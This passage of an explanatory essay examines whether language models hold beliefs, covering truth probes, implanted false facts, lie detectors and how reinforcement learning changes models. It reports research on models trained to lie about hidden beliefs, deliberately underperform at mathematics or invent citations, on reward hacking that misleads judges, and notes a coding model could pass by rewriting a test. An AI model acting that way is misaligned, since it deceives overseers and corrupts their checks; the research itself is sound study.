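Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30b, a base model from Meta. The first, from Azaria and Mitchell, is trained on statements labelled true or false. When they trained it on some subjects and tested it on others, its accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, depending on the subject and the layer. They then tested it on negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". It had seen no negations in training, and its accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Even after they added the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to its training, its accuracy reached only 53 to 60 per cent.

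The second method, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimize

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent for many combinations of model and dataset. On GPT-J, the only model they tested of the same general type as ChatGPT, accuracy was 62 per cent.

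On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann got scores between 50 and 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest score the method allows. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one, although about half of each were true. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Such a probe can still have a training loss close to the minimum of 0. If it gives 0.97 to "The earth is flat" and 0.03 to "The earth is not flat", its loss is (1 − 0.97 − 0.03)² + 0.03² = 0.0009.

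This wasn't an exact replication, because Levinstein and Herrmann used short factual sentences, while Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts such as film reviews. They expect that better data preparation could prevent the probe from detecting negations. Their deeper objection is that many properties satisfy the same consistency requirement. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't both.

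#### Truth directions

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark got better results in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used simple, uncontroversial statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements separated along a direction, and probes trained on one subject often worked on another. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, so the truth direction was not simply a measure of how probable the words were.

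Marks and Tegmark then shifted the model's activations along the direction, which could make it label a false statement true or a true one false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but they had prompted it to label statements. The direction may matter when a model has to judge truth but have little effect when it writes a travel guide. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the evidence on use unclear.

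Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why negation caused so much trouble. They found two directions, a general one for truth and another that reverses when a statement is negated. To see how this could mislead a probe, give each statement a score of +1 or −1 on each direction:

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | General + 2 × reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | +1 | +1 | +3 |
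| Affirmative, false | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Negated, true | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Negated, false | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions. If it relies more on the reversing one, as in the last column, it classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. One would expect a milder version of this to produce scores below 50 per cent on negations, so such scores don't show that the model lacked a general distinction between truth and falsehood.

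Even a direction that handles negation might track something close to truth, such as what experts believe. Friedman and Duede add that the direction might reflect acceptance instead of belief. A barrister can accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it. Her acceptance depends on the practical situation, whereas her belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same outside court. They think that probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, and that researchers need to observe how a model behaves as the evidence and the stakes change.

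### How deeply can training implant a fact?

Researchers can also study beliefs by creating them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave language models false facts and tested how far the models treated them like things they already knew. They checked whether a model applied the false fact to related questions, whether it kept to the fact when challenged or told to check its own reasoning, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from the model's genuine knowledge.

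Neither stating a fact in the prompt nor editing a few of the model's weights implanted it deeply, but further training on invented documents written as if the fact were true often did. After training on many such documents about an unusual oven temperature for cakes, for example, a model would use that temperature in recipes and defend it when questioned. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. Models abandoned these claims more easily, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge.

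Training on the invented documents uses ordinary next-token prediction, so the results are direct evidence that this objective can produce states that play much of the role of a belief. However, the models had already been through other training, and the documents' claims were false. Prediction led the models to adopt what the documents said, as Shanahan would expect. The models' resistance to absurd claims is harder to explain if a model only stores each text separately, because a new claim seems to need to fit with what the model has already learned.

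Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested something similar at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models to assume that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, and to deny knowing this if asked. They then gave the models tasks where the user's gender is relevant but not stated. In French, for instance, the word for "went" in "I went to the bakery" can change with the speaker's gender. A version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 used the gender it was trained to assume in 60 per cent of cases, and a version of Qwen 3.6 did so in 78 per cent. The researchers didn't expect 100 per cent, because a model can often do such tasks acceptably without drawing on the user's gender. An older model from other researchers, trained to think the user was a woman, still assumed a man 23 per cent of the time.

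### Can anyone tell what a model believes?

Cooney and colleagues built these models to test lie detectors. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. The researchers also looked at seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

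This makes detectors hard to test. Researchers can confirm that a detector has caught a lie only if they know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They selected training examples in which the reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief and the answer denied it. They used these examples to make 13 models, some of which deliberately did badly at mathematics or invented academic citations.

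The researchers tried four lie detectors. One was a separate language model that read the transcript, including the reasoning. Two were probes on the tested model's activations, and the fourth used the probabilities that model gave to "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers identified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

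All four detectors worked fairly well when a prompt told models to lie about trivia, and across 31 models they did better on the more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, median scores for the probes and the yes-or-no detector fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

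That conclusion is about the probes. The models' translations suggest that a hidden state was guiding what they wrote, even though the probes could barely detect the lies about it. One probe scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the same kind of lie about gender, which suggests that the training had changed something the probe relied on. These failures don't show that models lack beliefs, but they do mean we can't assume that a probe reads beliefs.

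### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

The strongest evidence against belief-like states comes from domains that researchers know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. They learned to give directions in which nearly every turn was possible. If predicting next tokens accurately were enough, the transformers would count as having learned the street map.

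Vafa and colleagues devised two further tests, and the transformers did badly on them. The first checks whether a model accepts the same onward journeys after two routes that lead to the same junction, as it should if it has a consistent map. The second checks whether it distinguishes routes that lead to different junctions, by accepting some onward journeys after one that it rejects after the other. No single map fits the behavior of a model that allows a left turn at a junction when the route arrives from the north but treats the same onward journey as impossible when the route arrives from the east, though such a model may still give good directions on common routes.

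The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's directions. These maps contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. The errors mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Detours at about 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds for a transformer trained on the shortest routes. One trained on random routes performed much better.

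On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games did well, but the version trained on championship games did not. This fits Li and colleagues' results for the championship network, whose top prediction was an illegal move 5 per cent of the time. Even the best probes got over 9 per cent of its squares wrong. It had seen far fewer games, and expert players avoid many legal moves, so its training did less to make it learn the whole board. Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models seating puzzles, and found that a model could solve many of them while failing the tests of consistency.

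A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests what a model relies on when it learns a new task. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. The formula that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the solar systems they used. They also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

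The paper compares the orbit model to Kepler, who described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them. But Kepler had true beliefs about where Mars would be, which limits what the result proves. A model can track positions without tracking forces, and an objective that rewards only positions does little to make it learn forces as well. The Othello result is also compatible with the probes, because a network can represent the whole board, as the edits show, and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns something new from a few examples.

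These were mostly small networks trained on a single kind of data, so the result may not carry over to large language models, whose training text describes maps and gravity in many different ways. But they give critics a reason not to accept accurate prediction as proof of a coherent picture, even when a network has been trained on millions of examples.

### Scoring the findings

The states that researchers have found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions to different degrees:

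| | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Othello board (random games)** | Very high | High | Untested: only one subject | Strong: edits change the predicted moves |
| **Truth directions in large models** | High on simple facts | Mixed: early probes failed on negation | Moderate: often works across subjects | Some, mainly when the model is judging truth |
| **Implanted facts** | Not applicable: the facts are false | Better for plausible facts than absurd ones | Poor for the lie detectors | Good: models apply the facts to new tasks |
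| **Taxi routes** | High for turns, low for streets | Poor | Untested: only one subject | Works on usual routes, fails after detours |

Accuracy is the easiest condition to meet. The results on coherence depend heavily on what a network needed to learn in order to predict its training data. With random Othello games, almost any mistake about the board leads to worse predictions, while championship games and the shortest taxi routes leave out large parts of the domain. This suggests examining a language model subject by subject instead of expecting one answer for the whole model.

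A direction that works for both cities and Spanish words is encouraging evidence of uniformity. But a probe that fails when a model has learned to deceive would be of little use for finding out what the model really believes. The model might still have the belief in a form the probe can't read, so a low uniformity score is as much evidence against the probe as against the model having the belief.

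The use criterion has the best causal evidence, but that evidence comes mostly from internal states that concern a board, a rhyme or the length of a line. Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical umbrella test is harder to pass because altering the state must change the model's advice. The experiments on truth directions come close to meeting this test, but they mostly measured whether the model called a sentence true or false.

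## Are current models still only next-token predictors?

Companies train nearly every chatbot further after pre-training, so a critic who says that a language model was trained only to predict text is describing just the first stage. Whether the description fits the models of 2025 and 2026 depends on what the later stages reward.

### Training after pre-training

*LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) explains that developers begin with supervised fine-tuning because a base model given the prompt "Write an article about American football" might just continue the sentence with "and its influence on television in America". They collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to predict each reply token by token. They usually compute the loss only on the reply, but it is the same loss as in pre-training. Fine-tuning can use far less text than pre-training. FLAN, an early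 model of this kind, was pre-trained on 2.49 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on about 250 million. This stage is consistent with the critic's argument, because it is still next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is different. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair of replies, its loss is

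loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, preferred reply) − *r*(*x*, other reply)),

where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, it is 1.31.

The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to increase

average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*))] + γ × average of ln *p*(pre-training text).

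*p* is the model's current probability for a text, *q* is its probability before this stage began, and β and γ are constants that the engineers choose. The middle term keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. For example, a reply that has become ten times as likely has 2.3β subtracted from its score. The last term is ordinary next-token prediction, but Dalvi points out that the first term is not, because it scores a whole reply by how much people would like it.

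The third method replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, documented how they used it at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, including its working. A program compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave a reward if it was correct. (The model also got a reward for laying out its answer in the required format.) Each answer then received a score relative to the others:

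*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every answer earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

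During this training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its steps, often after the word "wait", and to try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the format and the final answer. Its answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read, so Guo and colleagues trained the main model, DeepSeek-R1, with a combination of example answers, automatic checks and preference rewards.

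### The grandmaster's move and the winning move

The education writer Stephen Downes quotes Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and learns partly from games it generates by its own exploration. Both take in a position and produce a move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second one a next-move predictor.

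Suppose that in some chess position, 80 per cent of grandmasters move a bishop, which wins 55 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent move a knight, which wins 65 per cent of the time. A program trained to predict grandmasters' moves has the lowest loss if it gives these moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A program trained to win does best if it always moves the knight, even if no grandmaster had ever considered that move.

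R1-Zero's training resembled the second program's. Its developers supplied questions and a way of checking the answers, but no worked solutions for it to match. If the 400th token of its working was "wait", there was no reference text to compare that token with, so nobody could have calculated the pre-training loss. Training made the token more likely if the final answer was correct and less likely if it was wrong.

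R1-Zero still outputs probabilities for the next token, as a next-token predictor does, but they are no longer forecasts of what some writer would put. Dalvi compares them to a chess program's probabilities for its own next move. The argument that language models have the wrong history for belief relies on the premise that they were trained only to predict text, which is false of R1-Zero.

### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

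Hussain and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was often no longer correct to say that models are trained only to predict the next token. They added that the vast majority of data and compute still went into pre-training, and cited the work on DeepSeek-R1.

The figures for R1 support them. Guo and colleagues report 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of example answers. They don't give the hours for pre-training, but they say that the base model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning. On that assumption, the 147,000 hours come to 0.3 to 1.0 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1 to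 3 per cent of the pre-training figure. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the money than of the operations, because pre-training uses the chips more efficiently.

The share has grown since then. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that AI companies were now focusing on scaling up reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this focus with the years up to 2023, when much of OpenAI's progress came from increasing pre-training a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

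The highest public figures for compute used after a base model's pre-training come from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute to post-train the coding model than was used to pre-train its base model. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85 per cent of the compute to "additional training and RL". These are a company's own claims about specialised models, and the 85 per cent may include more next-token prediction. Composer 2, for instance, had further pre-training on a code-heavy mix of text before its reinforcement learning, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

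The companies behind the leading chatbots don't appear to have published comparable figures. The description "mostly trained to predict the next token" was probably accurate for most models in early 2025, but it seems to be wrong for at least one commercial model of 2026. Nobody outside the companies can say how many other models it is wrong for.

### Shanahan's answer

Shanahan considered fine-tuning in his original paper and thought it made little difference. He writes that the result is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed". He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, who is revered and reviled by equal numbers of people. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or a crude insult. If human raters favour neutral replies, a fine-tuned model will write something like "a well-known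 politician" instead.

On Shanahan's view, the user hasn't asked either the base model or the fine-tuned model for its opinion of Frump. The question to the fine-tuned model is nearly the same as the question to the base model, except that it is about which likely words users and raters would approve of.

Shanahan suggests thinking of a fine-tuned model as a base model whose training text included many extra passages of the kind that raters like. Conversely, he says, engineers could in principle train a model by approval alone, given an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time. The model would start by producing random tokens, and the raters would reward the occasional meaningful fragment, such as "the cat". It would progress to longer phrases, then whole sentences, and eventually have abilities comparable to those of a conventionally trained model.

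The idea of extra passages fits the Frump case well, since raters could easily write neutral sentences about him. It fits R1-Zero less well, because the extra passages would have to be successful solutions in the model's own style, and nobody had written any before reinforcement learning found them. Once they exist, though, another model can learn from them by plain next-token prediction. Guo and colleagues passed R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples.

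A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent is also hard to describe as a slight skew. Shanahan could still say that R1-Zero models a distribution of tokens, because anything that outputs token probabilities does. In the same sense, the chess program that plays to win models the games of imaginary players who always choose the best move. We therefore can't use that description to decide whether a system has beliefs.

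Shanahan concludes from his thought experiment that "the nature of the final product" matters more than the process that produced it, though he says the process matters too. This is a problem for anyone who argues from training. If training for prediction and training for approval could produce the same model, knowing which one engineers used isn't enough to determine what the model contains. Critics who agree with Shanahan therefore have to examine the finished model. Those who think belief requires a particular history can reject his conclusion, but then they can't dismiss post-training as a slight skew, because it is part of the model's history. Shanahan's main argument is unaffected, since it concerns what a finished model has access to.

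### "Just a reward maximizer"

Calling R1-Zero "just a reward maximizer" instead of a next-token predictor still describes only its training objective, not how it produces answers. The reward depended on a correct final answer, which a model might reach by recalling a similar problem, by a lucky guess or by working it out.

The same objection applies to some people who reject the "just next-token prediction" slogan. Dalvi writes that language models are agents that try to maximize their perceived reward. But being trained with rewards doesn't show that a model is trying to get them, just as being a product of natural selection doesn't show that a monk is trying to have children.

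Changing the reward changes which mistakes training discourages. The pre-training loss gives a model credit for repeating a common error, but a program that checks sums does not. Because the program checks only the result, it may still give full credit to an answer whose working contains false statements.

Preference rewards favour whatever the judge approves of. For R1, Guo and colleagues had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge which of two replies was more helpful, and trained the reward model on its choices. When they trained a language model against this reward for too long, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming-contest problems fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that such rewards were feasible only once the earlier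 stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Human judges can be misled too. Dalvi cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which evaluators liked a model's answers and code more as training went on, even though the model was getting worse at the tasks.

R1's test results show a similar split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, R1-Zero scored 24.7 per cent and R1 scored 87.6 per cent. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they scored 30.3 and 30.1 per cent. The judge preferred R1's replies far more often, but R1 was no more accurate on the factual questions. If a belief must come from a process that selects for truth, reinforcement learning is a stronger reason to credit R1 with beliefs about mathematics than with beliefs about general facts.

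### Does post-training build anything new?

If reinforcement learning only brought out what pre-training had built, a critic could treat it as a detail. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether it does more than that. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what the base model already does, because base models given many attempts at a problem succeed at least as often as the trained versions. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Training that raises its chance on a single attempt to 80 per cent may therefore make it more reliable without letting it solve many new problems. Yuan and colleagues argue instead that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones. Sun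 and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

Shen and colleagues tested the question with chess, in an experiment that resembles McGoldrick's contrast. They trained small language models to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. Finally, they rewarded the models for solving puzzles, but only if every move was correct. On easy puzzles, this last stage mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could raise the probability of correct moves that the models had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Success on the first attempt rose throughout, though for the larger models, success within 16 attempts hardly changed.

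Reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen what a model learned in pre-training, at least in chess, but it depends heavily on that earlier training. The loss at the end of pre-training predicted well how a model would do after reinforcement learning. Rush reports the same relationship for Composer 2. Guo and colleagues also credit their base model. They think the large amount of mathematics and code in its training text enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

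It is unclear how much compute developers should shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning. For Shen and colleagues' model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total compute budget grew. In the mathematical analysis from *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first but falls at larger budgets.

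The amount of information in the rewards also limits what R1-Zero could have learned from them. It trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the marks together come to less than a megabyte. Pre-training, by comparison, had corrected the model on trillions of tokens. Marks on maths and coding problems can teach a model which methods work, but if R1-Zero has a state that places Burundi south of Rwanda, it almost certainly came from pre-training. A critic asking whether that state is a belief can therefore still reasonably ask what next-token prediction produces.

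### Models that can check

For Shanahan, belief in the fullest sense requires the ability to update in the light of evidence from the world, a condition that concerns more than training. R1-Zero doesn't meet it by writing "wait". R1 can't use a search engine or run code, so when it reconsiders a step, it can draw only on the user's prompt, its own text and its weights.

Many other systems can use tools. SemiAnalysis describes how OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on a picture, do calculations and reason further before it answers. This lets it work out where someone took a photograph, a task it was not explicitly trained for. Cursor applies reinforcement learning to its coding models in realistic versions of the programming sessions they work in.

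Suppose a coding model writes a program that relies on a function returning names in alphabetical order. It runs the program, reads that a test has failed, prints the list, sees that the names are out of order and adds a line to sort them. The failure reaches the model as text, but that text comes from running the program, not from a person's description of the function. The test would have failed even if every manual had said that the function sorts names. The base model in the Burundi example had no protection against a mistake that all its sources shared, but running the program gives the coding model some.

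A model that learns by running its own code resembles a system Shanahan imagined, which checks its hypotheses about pictures. He was readier to accept talk of belief for that system. But the model's weights stay fixed outside training, so it may repeat a mistake in its next session. It could also make a test pass by rewriting the test, and passing would then not show that it had corrected anything.

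A model can't find out where Burundi is by running code, and if it searches the web, it mostly finds more human writing. Bob also relies on human writing when he consults Wikipedia. Shanahan still distinguishes the two cases. He writes that when Alice looks up Burundi, she does more than update a model of word sequences, because she is a language-using animal who shares a world with other speakers.

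He would also want to know how varied a system's interactions with the world are, since he was unimpressed by robots that perform a few simple actions in a controlled setting. A coding model can do far more than those robots, but nearly all of its actions take place inside a computer. It also hasn't learned to speak by doing things with other people. Those objections would apply equally to a system trained only on approval, without any next-token prediction.
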